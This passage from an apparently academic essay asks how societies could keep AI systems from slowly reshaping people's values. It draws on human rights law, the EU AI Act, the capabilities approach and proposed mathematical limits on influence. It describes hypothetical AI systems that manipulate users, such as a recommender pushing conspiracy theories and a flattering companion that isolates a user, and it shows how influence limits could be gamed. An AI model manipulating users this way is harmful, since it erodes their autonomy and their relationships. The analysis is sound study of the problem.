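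The downside is that the floor contains few rules. Gabriel notes that negative rights have wide support but rule out only some actions, while positive rights would give designers more guidance but have much less support. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same. Having few rules reduces this danger because fewer of them could be wrong. The floor can still leave out something important, and Bajgar and Horenovsky expect people to later add rights for animals, and perhaps for digital minds.

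### Freedom of thought and opinion

Most rights protect people's bodies, property or actions, and an AI could change what someone values without affecting any of these. Freedom of thought bears most directly on the loop. Under Articles 18 and 19 of the 1966 Covenant, everyone has this freedom and may hold opinions without interference. Governments may restrict what people express, for example to protect someone's reputation, but not what they think, so the right to hold an opinion is one of the few without exceptions.

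What counts as interference is much less clear. The Covenant also protects people's freedom to seek and receive ideas, so persuasion alone can't be a violation. Bajgar and Horenovsky imagine a recommender system that leads a user into conspiracy theories because believers click more predictably. When they asked GPT-3, an early language model, whether this plan violated the spirit of human rights, its response was that the plan was manipulation and violated freedom of thought. That case is easy to judge, but the assistant that helped someone reconsider what children owe their parents is harder, because it did roughly what a well-meaning friend might have done.

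Several people have proposed more specific rights. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests a right to mental security, which would forbid AI systems from lying to people. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno propose rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. That last right comes closest to covering drift, because it concerns whether someone remains the same person over time. But if judges read it broadly, it would also stop an AI from persuading anyone to adopt better values, and it would become the kind of fixed target the sceptic predicts.

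### What the law on manipulation covers

The EU AI Act prohibits some forms of influence. Under Article 5, nobody may sell or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
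4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the ban to general-purpose chatbots, whose developers must build in safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and that regulators should consider cumulative effects and whether people can recover. The ban on subliminal techniques also covers influence on how people form values and opinions, though the forum expects this to be difficult to apply.

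Some invented cases show where the limits probably are:

| Case | Covert or deceptive technique | Significant harm | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app hides messages in music that push listeners into ruinous loans | Yes | Financial | Yes |
| A chatbot lies to a lonely user until they stop taking their medicine | Yes | Physical | Yes |
| An assistant openly gives true but one-sided arguments, and a carer stops believing that children owe their parents care | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably not |
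| Over ten years, people who use a convenient assistant come to prefer leaving decisions to it | No | None they would recognise | No |

An anchor against drift is most needed in the last two cases. A change in values is not in itself one of the listed harms, and people whose values have changed will often deny that anything bad has happened to them. Regulators would also have to establish what these people would have decided without the AI, which may be impossible after years of use.

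The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, although the Commission's guidelines are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission cites the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly. In April 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's website still reported that no enforcement actions under the Act had emerged.

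The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. It requires governments to protect, among other things, people's ability to form opinions freely. The Council of Europe (2026) reports that the treaty had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026 and that the EU had ratified it a month earlier. It takes effect about three months after five parties, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In mid-2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed no start date next to the EU's ratification.

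The treaty also lets governments choose how to deal with private companies, which run most of the assistants people use. A government can apply the treaty's obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine has chosen the second option, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

### Whether the floor stays still

In 1972, police on the Isle of Man gave Anthony Tyrer, who was 15, three strokes of the birch for assaulting another pupil. In *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by six to one that this was degrading punishment, which the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) forbids. The island's attorney general had argued that birching didn't outrage local opinion. The island's parliament had voted 31 to 1 to keep it, and a petition in its favour had 31,000 signatures in an electorate of about 45,000. The judges called the Convention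 a "living instrument", to be read in the light of present-day conditions, and said that common standards in other European states had influenced them.

A floor interpreted this way protects against local drift. If an assistant used only on the Isle of Man had made birching popular there, the judges would still have compared the island with the rest of Europe. But if the same few assistants changed opinion across Europe, the standard the judges compare against would change too.

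The change would at least be slow. The British Institute of Human Rights' *The Living Instrument & Margin of Appreciation Principles* explains that the Court needs consensus across many countries before it develops the law in this way. *Between Forbearance and Audacity*, a study of the ban on torture and degrading treatment, finds that the early Court could widen the ban only when the stakes were low and a consensus was emerging. The floor therefore resembles the slowly revised anchor in the loop equations, which prevented most but not all of the drift.

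Interpreting rights in light of present-day conditions does not guarantee that protection will only increase. Even if judges adopted a rule that rights may expand but never shrink, they could not always follow it, because rights conflict. A ruling that gives a politician more privacy can reduce a journalist's freedom.

The dissenting judge, Gerald Fitzmaurice, accused the majority of using the Convention for penal reform, which was not its purpose. He argued that people had never generally considered corporal punishment degrading for juveniles. He admitted that his own education might have coloured his view, since masters and older boys at his school had often beaten pupils, and he couldn't remember anyone feeling degraded. We would expect that if beating wasn't degrading, but also if the boys had got used to it. People who have grown up with AI may give equally ambiguous evidence about how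 it has affected them.

An originalist would keep a text's meaning from shifting by giving its words the meaning they had when people adopted it. For the European Convention, that is the meaning of 1950, which AI can't have influenced. But any moral mistakes in that meaning would stay too. In 1981, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Northern Ireland's laws against private homosexual acts violated the Convention. Similar laws were common in Europe in 1950, so an originalist court would probably have left them in place.

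Originalists answer that people should correct old mistakes by amending the text, so that elected politicians decide instead of judges. This is reasonable, but it leaves the decision to a public that AI may have influenced. The original meaning also leaves new cases open. Nobody in 1950 had a view on whether an assistant that chooses what you read interferes with your opinions, so today's judges still have to decide.

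Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects the principles of Article 1, which makes human dignity inviolable, or of Article 20, which makes Germany a democratic and social federal state. If the population drifted into indifference about dignity, even a unanimous vote in parliament couldn't remove the protection. But if a protected principle turned out to be a mistake, Germany could legally remove it only by adopting a new constitution.

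The clause also restricts only legislators, not the judges who interpret it. In a 1977 ruling on life imprisonment, the Federal Constitutional Court held that judgements about what dignity requires rest on the current state of knowledge and can't claim to be valid for all time. So the principle can't be amended, but its meaning can change. An originalist reading would keep the meaning constant too, which would give maximum protection against drift but leave no way to correct errors.

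### Whether rights are parochial, vague or silent

Critics call human rights parochial, and history partly supports that criticism. Much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948. The European Convention had a separate clause for colonies, and the European Court of Human Rights noted in Tyrer's case that the drafters had thought some colonies not civilised enough for the full Convention. But African states later adopted their own charter, and China's constitution has a chapter on rights, though people don't always enjoy the rights they have on paper. The objection is weakest against the short list Bajgar and Horenovsky would start with, because practically every country protects life, physical safety and property to some extent. It is stronger against detailed interpretations by one region's judges.

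Court judgments are a fairly good answer to the objection that human rights are too vague to guide a machine. Treaties use abstract words because governments agree on them more easily, and courts then apply those words to particular cases. According to Bajgar and Horenovsky, the European Court of Human Rights alone has issued more than 60,000 judgments from which an AI could learn. If the AI was still unsure, it could choose an option that people had already approved, or ask someone.

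This answer makes the floor less fixed, however, because the precise guidance comes from rulings, which can change. Most defendants so far have been people, companies or governments, so judges will have to write much of the guidance for AI while they and everyone around them are using AI.

Finally, someone's values can change completely without a violation of any right. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that technology could respect every right and still be far from what is best for people. They also expect their proposal to offer only limited protection against effects spread across a whole society, such as those of social media recommendations. A defender can fairly reply that rights are only meant to set a minimum, and that a ban on torture is no worse for leaving open how people should live. But people who gradually come to prefer leaving their decisions to software may never come close to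 having a right violated. A list of capabilities would at least give somebody a reason to check whether those people could still make the decisions themselves.

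## Capabilities as a guard against preferences shaped by AI

People with few options often adjust by wanting little. Satisfying preferences formed this way, called adaptive preferences, is poor evidence that people are doing well. The capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen began and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, measures how well people are doing by what they are able to do or be, as well as by what they say they want. An AI that had to protect those abilities couldn't succeed just by changing people's wishes.

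### Sour grapes and contented widows

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, turned this into an objection to the view that we should just satisfy people's desires. If desires adapted without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use the view to decide what to do. The view also seems wrong about the fox, who no longer wants the grapes but would have been better off with them.

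Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development* that Elster's definition of adaptive preferences covers only changes that happen without people's awareness or control. It leaves out changes that come from learning, working on one's own character, or manipulation by somebody else. A chatbot that accidentally made people want less company could produce adaptive preferences in Elster's sense, but if its designers intended this, he would call it manipulation.

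Sen was more concerned with people who had always been deprived. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent rated their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. Some widows may have felt worse than they admitted, in which case their answers were misleading for a different reason.

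Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to question it. Afterwards they washed more, protected their food from flies and demanded water and electricity from the local government. They were also much more discontented, but they wouldn't choose to go back. The programme would look like a failure if it were judged only by how satisfied the women were with their conditions.

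### Two ways to satisfy a preference

Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that you can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. Suppose someone wants to see friends four evenings a week and manages one. If satisfaction is what they get divided by what they want, they score 25 per cent. An AI can raise this to 100 per cent by helping them arrange three more evenings, or by getting them to want only one. The second method may be much easier, since it doesn't depend on anyone else being free.

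Maximizing the score does not favour the first method, and nobody can tell from the score which method a system used. This is a problem for what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls "preferentist" approaches, which define alignment as satisfying people's preferences as fully as possible. Forbidding the AI to change preferences wouldn't quite solve the problem, because Zinke argues that changing them is sometimes right. For example, a friend does you a favour by helping you stop longing for someone who has married someone else.

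*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests looking at people's satisfaction and also at whether they have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims.

### What people are able to do and be

In the capabilities approach, a functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, compares a famine victim with Gandhi fasting in protest against British rule. Both were undernourished, but only Gandhi had the opportunity to eat.

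The opportunity has to be real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of someone who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport. Similarly, a cancel button doesn't enable someone to leave an AI service if they can't get through a week without it. We also have to consider opportunities together. A poor single parent may be able to hold a job or look after the children properly, but not both. The combinations open to a person make up their capability set.

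London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, put this in a formula to assess whether AI systems benefit people. A person turns resources x into functionings b, depending on their own characteristics c and the society s they live in:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here f is the way a person chooses to use their resources, and their freedom is the set of every b they could reach. An AI system is a new resource, and since they don't have to use it, at first it can only add to the set. But the model holds c and s constant. Over several years, AI companions could reduce a person's confidence with strangers, which is part of c, and keep their neighbours at home, which changes s. The set could then shrink even though the person has more resources than before.

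### A list of ten or no list

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, which includes forming and examining a plan of life; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that governments should guarantee everyone a minimum of each, and that more of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

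Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities would set a minimum for what people must be able to do and be, like human rights but broader. It would rule out an AI leaving people unable to plan their own lives, even if they no longer minded. Nussbaum allows revisions to the list and leaves the details to each country, and people can ignore any opportunity on it. But the same ten capabilities would stay protected whatever people came to want, so the list is closer to a fixed target than anything Sen proposes.

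Sen is willing to name important capabilities but refuses to fix a "cemented" list that can't respond to what citizens come to understand and value. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he had already compared such a list to a mausoleum. He wants public discussion to select and weigh capabilities for each purpose, so his version is a procedural anchor. Its weakness is that AI may influence the discussion. People who have grown used to leaving decisions to software may see little need to protect practical reason.

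Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen's procedure has fixed content too. It assumes that deliberation and personal autonomy are valuable, rather than establishing this through deliberation. This is arguably an advantage for an anchor, because a procedure with no fixed content would let people decide through deliberation to stop deliberating.

Critics of Nussbaum ask what entitles a philosopher to write the list of central capabilities. She answers that she revised it after discussions with academics from different cultures and with women's groups, under conditions meant to prevent hierarchy and intimidation. Her list also predates assistants built on large language models, so they can't have influenced its wording, though they could still influence how people interpret it. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, propose auditing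 medical AI by its effect on the central capabilities, but note that technology can change our idea of what a capability is. Social media, for example, has affected how people think about relationships, and so about affiliation.

Neither version fully covers how people come to act as they do. Sen imagines Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to do so. She does what she wanted but loses some freedom. Sen concludes that capabilities need separate principles about fair processes alongside them. An AI that steered people while leaving all their options open would also call for such principles.

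### Five years with an AI companion

Suppose Nora starts using an AI companion. All the numbers are invented.

| Year | Satisfaction with her social life, out of 10 | Friends who would come if she called | Chance that she could leave the service if she tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6 | 90% |
| 1 | 7.0 | 5 | 75% |
| 3 | 8.2 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 8.8 | 1 | 30% |

Nobody forced or deceived her. The companion was always available and never in a bad mood, so she put off calling her friends, and they gradually stopped calling her.

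Her life improved throughout on the satisfaction measure. She would probably pass an endorsement test too, since on reflection she might say that she used to find her friends tiring and now has the company she likes. But a capability measure would show that she has lost five of her six friends and two thirds of her chance of leaving.

Unlike the fox, which stopped wanting the grapes once it could not have them, Nora lost interest in her friends first and then lost them because she had stopped calling. A capability measure can therefore serve as an early warning. In year 3 she still had three friends, and somebody could have told her what was happening while it was fairly easy to reverse.

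Now suppose Nora was isolated at the start. She had nobody to call and rated her social life at 3 out of 10. The companion encouraged her to get to know a neighbour, and after five years she was in the same position as in the first story. The companion still does well on satisfaction and endorsement. Its result on capabilities is now mixed, because she has gained a friend but become much less able to leave.

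If we set a minimum of three friends, Nora falls short in year 5 of both stories and needs help in both. Compared with her own past, she has lost a great deal in the first story and may have gained overall in the second. A threshold is useful for finding people who need help, but it can't show whether the companion harmed them. A comparison over time is better for that, although friends also move away for reasons unrelated to AI.

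The experimental evidence covers only weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. People who talked to an AI that readily affirmed their views became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Given a choice of AI styles, most people preferred this one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. The findings resemble the beginning of Nora's first story, but three weeks is too short to tell whether people would lose their friends.

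*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that companions encourage time with friends and family, and that designers let the relationship end without undue distress. Those measures would address both declines in Nora's table.

### Counting options without asking what people want

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI that protects people's power to reach goals without learning what anyone currently wants. For each of many possible goals, it estimates how likely a person would be to attain that goal if they had it. It then squares these probabilities and adds them up, which gives roughly the number of goals the person could attain. Squaring gives more weight to reliability, so two goals with a 50% chance each count half as much as one certain goal. The full formula also discounts goals that take longer to reach and counts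 the people with the least power most heavily.

With four goals and more invented probabilities, Nora's score comes out like this:

| Goal | Sociable at the start | Isolated at the start | Year 5 in both stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a friend's help in an emergency | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Spend Saturday with friends | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Leave the service | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Have a conversation at three in the morning | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
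| Sum of squares | 2.52 | 0.84 | 1.08 |

Her score falls by more than half if she began with friends and rises slightly if she began without them. The aim stays the same when her preferences change, which is an advantage over a target that follows them. The estimates also allow for how people actually behave. An older measure of "empowerment" assumes that people use their options as well as possible, so it would count Nora's cancel button in full even if she couldn't bring herself to press it.

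However, the result depends on how one divides the goals. Suppose we split the late-night conversation into four goals, for talking about films, football, work and grief, and give each the same probabilities as before. The sociable Nora's score rises from 2.79 to 3.51, and the companion appears to have empowered her. So it matters who divides the goals, just as it matters who writes the list. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the possible goals from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, which would put that choice partly inside the loop. They also offer a version that doesn't need a separate set of goals.

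The AI's help also counts as part of a person's power, so someone who could get almost anything by asking an AI, and almost nothing without it, might score well. The proposal is still theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham leave testing to a companion paper.

Nussbaum's list gives more weight to particular kinds of power. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) applies the list to automated decisions. If people can't understand these decisions, they may be less able to exercise practical reason, and if they can't contest them, they lose some control over their environment.

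### Whether protecting capabilities is paternalistic

Nora could reasonably reply that her social life is her own business. Nussbaum answers this kind of objection by making capability the aim, so Nora is free to see nobody as long as she could see people if she wanted to. People often stop using an option without wanting to abolish it. Nussbaum describes a Muslim woman in Pakistan, Hamida Khala, who regretted giving up the veil but vehemently opposed making it compulsory. Nora might likewise enjoy being alone and still want someone to call in an emergency.

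This is a good answer in principle but hard to apply, because functionings are almost always easier to measure than capabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A developer can count how often Nora calls her friends but would struggle to find out who would come if she called. If the number of calls becomes the target, the companion will nag her to make calls she doesn't want to make. London and Heidari also warn that remedying a lack of capability doesn't by itself count as assistance. It has to help people pursue their own projects, or it may be unjustified paternalism.

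Some capabilities also depend on other people. If Nora's friends have companions of their own and no longer go out, no change to her companion will restore her Saturdays out with them.

### Telling adaptation from a change of mind

Some adaptation is good for people. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people are better off dropping such ambitions. Her adjusted preference fails Elster's test for autonomy, which is whether the person was free to do otherwise, because she was never free to become a leading opera singer. She contrasts her case with that of Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay, and who didn't think this was wrong. To explain why only Jayamma's adjustment is a problem, we need an account of what people have a right to expect. A list of capabilities provides one, so critics who reject such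 a list need another way to distinguish the cases.

One alternative test is whether the change reverses. Elster thinks that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances do, whereas changes that come from learning tend to last. Nussbaum observes that women who have learned to read don't want to go back. But people who depend on an AI may not want to go back either, so this test is much weaker here. Nussbaum considers a similar worry, that any political system could justify itself by pointing to desires it had formed. She grants that this would be a powerful objection if people's desires were entirely adaptive.

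*Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out the philosopher Serene Khader's definition of an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person might be persuaded to change by examining it and experiencing better conditions. Khader denies that such preferences show a lack of autonomy. A woman who risks HIV infection because refusing her husband sex could mean losing his income and her physical safety, for example, may be making a rational choice between bad options. Khader warns outsiders not to assume that the woman would choose the same thing if she had better options, and not to mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

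Khader's definition fits Nora better in the second story, where she was isolated, than in the first, where she began with six friends. When she was isolated, she came to prefer the companion in bad conditions, and it may have been her best option. In the first story, her conditions were good until her new preference made them worse. The definition then applies only if we count the companion itself as a bad condition, even though she loses more in this story. Theories of adaptive preference grew out of work on poverty and oppression, and they may need to change to cover people who start with plenty of options.

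The reviewer objects that if a choice was rational in the circumstances, nothing is wrong with the preference, so it is unclear why we should call it adaptive. For an anchor, the label matters less than Khader's remedy. Khader wants outsiders and the people affected to work out together what flourishing requires, but admits this is difficult with people who really don't want to flourish. In Nora's case, somebody could put her back in touch with a few old friends, wait some months and then ask her again, without the companion's help, what she wants.

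## Rules for when a change of values is legitimate

Judging Nora's situation by a list of capabilities requires somebody to decide what a good social life requires. A criterion of legitimate change is another kind of anchor, and it avoids that decision because it applies only to how her values changed. Just as you can accept an election and still dislike the winner, you can accept how someone came to hold a value without approving of the value.

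Ammann (2023), in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, applies this idea to AI. Human values can change in acceptable and unacceptable ways, and AI systems increasingly affect which changes happen. These systems should therefore avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. Ammann judges a change by the process that produced it, because a change of values also changes the standard by which a person judges the result. Someone may see parenthood as a bad choice beforehand and as the best thing in their life afterwards, and neither viewpoint is neutral.

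### Three people who come to love jazz

Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects his friend hears something in the music that he doesn't. He spends weeks listening closely, struggles at first and gradually comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system starts recommending one jazz video after another. Within weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz.

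All three end up with the same value, so any difference in legitimacy must come from the process. Ammann proposes two tests: how far the person determined the change themselves, and whether they could still slow, stop or redirect it once it began. Daniel passes both. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then took away her control. Finley falls in between. Finley didn't set out to like jazz, the company behind the recommender mainly wanted to make money, and such feeds can become compulsive. But nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app.

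Ammann presents this account as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education, where adults deliberately shape the values of children who never asked for it. The account would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless everyone affected had a real say. Ammann accepts this drawback because giving up on legitimacy seems likely to lead to much worse outcomes.

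A harder problem is that the test of changing course covers only whether people can stop, while influence often changes whether they want to. Suppose users can always leave an AI service, and a tenth of them leave in the first month. If each remaining user's monthly chance of leaving stays at a tenth, 8 per cent are still there after two years. If using the service lowers that chance by a fifth every month, 60 per cent are still there, although they were just as free to leave.

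### Aspiration

Daniel's case is an example of what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) asks how people can deliberately acquire a value they don't yet have. They can't do it by endorsing the value, because they use the values they already hold to decide what to endorse. A feminist may realise that, given her other values, she ought to care about political activism, but that doesn't make her care about it.

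Training yourself is not enough either. Someone who joins a gym to become healthier already valued health. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson: if a new value follows from your old ones, you have only worked out what you were already committed to, and if it doesn't follow, the change is something that happened to you.

Callard's solution is to let the later self set the standard. Daniel tries to understand a jazz lover who hears what he can't yet hear, rather than designing one to suit his present tastes. His attempts succeed or fail by that person's standards. Callard calls his reason for listening proleptic. Part of it makes sense to him now, such as his inkling that his friend has found something worthwhile, and the rest will make sense only once he loves the music. This doesn't require the future to cause the past, since only the standard of success lies in the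 future.

Callard describes aspiration as work that parents and teachers can help with but can't do for you. By that standard, an AI assistant that explains what to listen for in a solo leaves Daniel to do the listening, whereas one that quietly adjusts his feed until he likes jazz has replaced his effort. Consent at the start isn't enough to make the change legitimate. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, explains that she rejects the idea that someone can just decide to be changed and then let the transformation run by itself. So it would count for little that a user had once clicked "agree" on an app that promised to make them more adventurous.

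*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a more critical review, objects that Callard's aspirants respect what they pursue but don't want to do it. Many people come to love jazz because they enjoyed it from the start, and a rule that required a struggle would rule out their change of values.

The later self's authority is a bigger problem for an anchor. Elsa's later self loves jazz as much as Daniel's does. Callard can reply that Elsa didn't work to become that person. But people can also work very hard to become a better self that an AI suggested to them.

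### Limits on how a system may change a person

Kanwal and Tran turn such criteria into mathematical constraints. At each step, their model tracks the state of the world, the person's layered preferences and beliefs, the AI's action, and the "interaction structure", which is how the AI presents information and asks for input. Together these determine, with some randomness, the world, preferences and beliefs at the next step. The AI tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole path, but may only use policies that meet five constraints.

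Kanwal and Tran call the constraints meta-preferences, a term they take from Franklin and colleagues. When people used preferences about preferences to weigh ordinary preferences, they ran into a regress. As constraints, meta-preferences restrict what the AI may do to the person and don't compete with ordinary preferences. The disadvantage is that even a very strong ordinary preference can't override them. They also needn't be the user's own. Kanwal and Tran chose these five partly based on psychological research, and grant that other choices are possible.

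| Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Disagreement between the layers of a person's preferences, added up over the whole path |
| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction with the path, judged from the person's final preferences |
| Bounded influence | The gap between the person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy, at each step and in total |
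| Epistemic integrity | Factual error in any belief that shapes preferences, which the system must not be expected to increase |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | No formula: the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open |

The coherence constraint is easy to satisfy in the wrong way. If someone works so hard to support their family that they neglect it, Kanwal and Tran would have that person revise the goal of earning more. But the measured disagreement would fall just as much if the person stopped caring about their family.

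The endorsement constraint has a more serious fault, which is that it can reject a partial manipulation but approve a complete one. Suppose a person's preferences lie on a line from 0 to 1, and their dissatisfaction is the distance between their final preferences and the way of life the system has led them into. The person starts at 0, and the system leads them into a life that suits someone at 0.75. If their final preferences are at 0.3, their dissatisfaction is 0.45, and the system probably fails. If their preferences reach 0.75, their dissatisfaction is zero, and the system passes. This happens because the constraint relies on the person's final preferences, which the system has had the longest time to influence.

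The later self is worth consulting because people learn. Daniel is a better judge of jazz after his weeks of listening than he was when he slept through the concert. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period. This would help, but the earlier the period begins, the more weight it gives to Daniel's judgment from before he started listening.

### Whether limits on influence repair the endorsement test

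The limits on influence could repair much of this fault, because a system that can't move someone's final preferences very far can't distort the final judgement much. With a maximum gap of 0.2, the system could take someone to 0.75 only if they would have reached at least 0.55 under the baseline policy.

The formulas don't quite do what Kanwal and Tran want, however. They intend to limit both the amount and the speed of influence. But the limit they give for speed applies to the size of the gap at each moment, and not to how fast the gap opens. The limit on the total counts a shift again for every step that it lasts. Here are three ways to move someone by 0.2 over 50 weeks, if they would otherwise have stayed at 0:

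| Path | Largest gap | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The whole shift in week 1 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| A steady rise over 50 weeks | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| The whole shift in week 46 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A budget of 6 would block only the shift in week 1. A sudden shift shortly before the person judges the result uses the least of the budget, and that is when it could most distort the judgement. A fairly easy fix is to limit how much the gap may grow from one week to the next.

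The gap is also a difference between averages. If a recommender system is equally likely to push someone toward either political extreme, their expected preferences stay near the middle, so the system passes the test even though it is almost certain to radicalise them.

The limits also cannot distinguish good influence from bad, since an insight and a piece of flattery count the same if they move a person equally far. Kanwal and Tran concede that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. The constraint on factual error helps somewhat because it rules out lying. But the assistant that gave a carer true but one-sided facts may not have made any single belief less accurate.

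These rules depend on choices the model leaves open: the tolerances, the measure of distance and the baseline. In the model, designers and institutions control the interaction structure, so in practice they would probably set the tolerances too, and companies have a commercial reason to set them loosely. Users could set their own, but people who have grown used to an AI's influence may allow more of it. Resetting the baseline too often can also make a limit ineffective. If the maximum gap is 0.1 and the company measures it each January from the user's current values, the user can move across the whole line in ten years without a violation. Finally, nobody can observe preferences directly, so the system has to infer them from its conversations with the user, which means it would supply the evidence on whether it had stayed within its limits.

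### The moral graph

The moral graph is an attempt to judge whether a change of values was for the better, which a limit on distance can't do. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another, for a particular kind of situation, if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might learn to act out of respect for the person they are talking to, and use that to decide when each should come first. Because the definition compares only two values at a time, it doesn't need a list of correct values or an ultimate standard.

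They tried the method with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, and one asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used. The trial then had three stages:

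1. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, interviewed participants about what a chatbot should pay attention to when it answers. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made in their own life. It then wrote up each person's value on a short card, which they could edit.
2. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Participants read three of these and said whether the person had become wiser.
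3. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the wiser one, for that kind of situation.

The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, which gives a value more credit when the values pointing to it rank highly themselves. Suppose ten people say that B is wiser than A, and three people say that C is wiser than B. B would win a simple vote count by ten to three, but PageRank ranks C first because C improves on B, which already improves on A.

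This can bring out expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. Participants also saw where their own value had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought its position was fair.

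People seem able to recognise an improvement on their own values, at least when it is one step away. But drift can happen in many small steps. If people judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and so on up to K, the ranking relies on the assumption that K is wiser than A. The trial didn't test chains that long, and people who hold A might find K appalling.

GPT-4's role also makes the process less reliable as an anchor. It conducted the interviews, chose which changes of value to present, and wrote stories designed to make them look like gains in wisdom. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which the arrows lead back to where they began. This suggests coherent judgement, but some of the coherence may come from GPT-4 rather than from people. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people, and they suggest using real stories from users'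 conversations instead. A simple check would be to write a story for each direction of a change and show the two stories to different people. If one story convinces most of its readers that moving from tact to honesty is a gain in wisdom, and the other convinces most of its readers of the reverse, the arrow only reflects how well the stories were written.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the moral graph as the main example in a larger programme to align AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments around them. The paper objects that a record of preferences cannot distinguish a society's rejection of slavery from a shift in taste. If a new value had to be a demonstrable improvement on the old one, a system could recognise the rejection of slavery as progress and would have a reason to resist harmful drift. The programme is still mostly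 theoretical. An anchor against drift needs a way to tell whether an AI is giving someone real moral help or subtly manipulating them, and the paper lists how to do this as an open question.

### Whether a rule of change can license its own replacement

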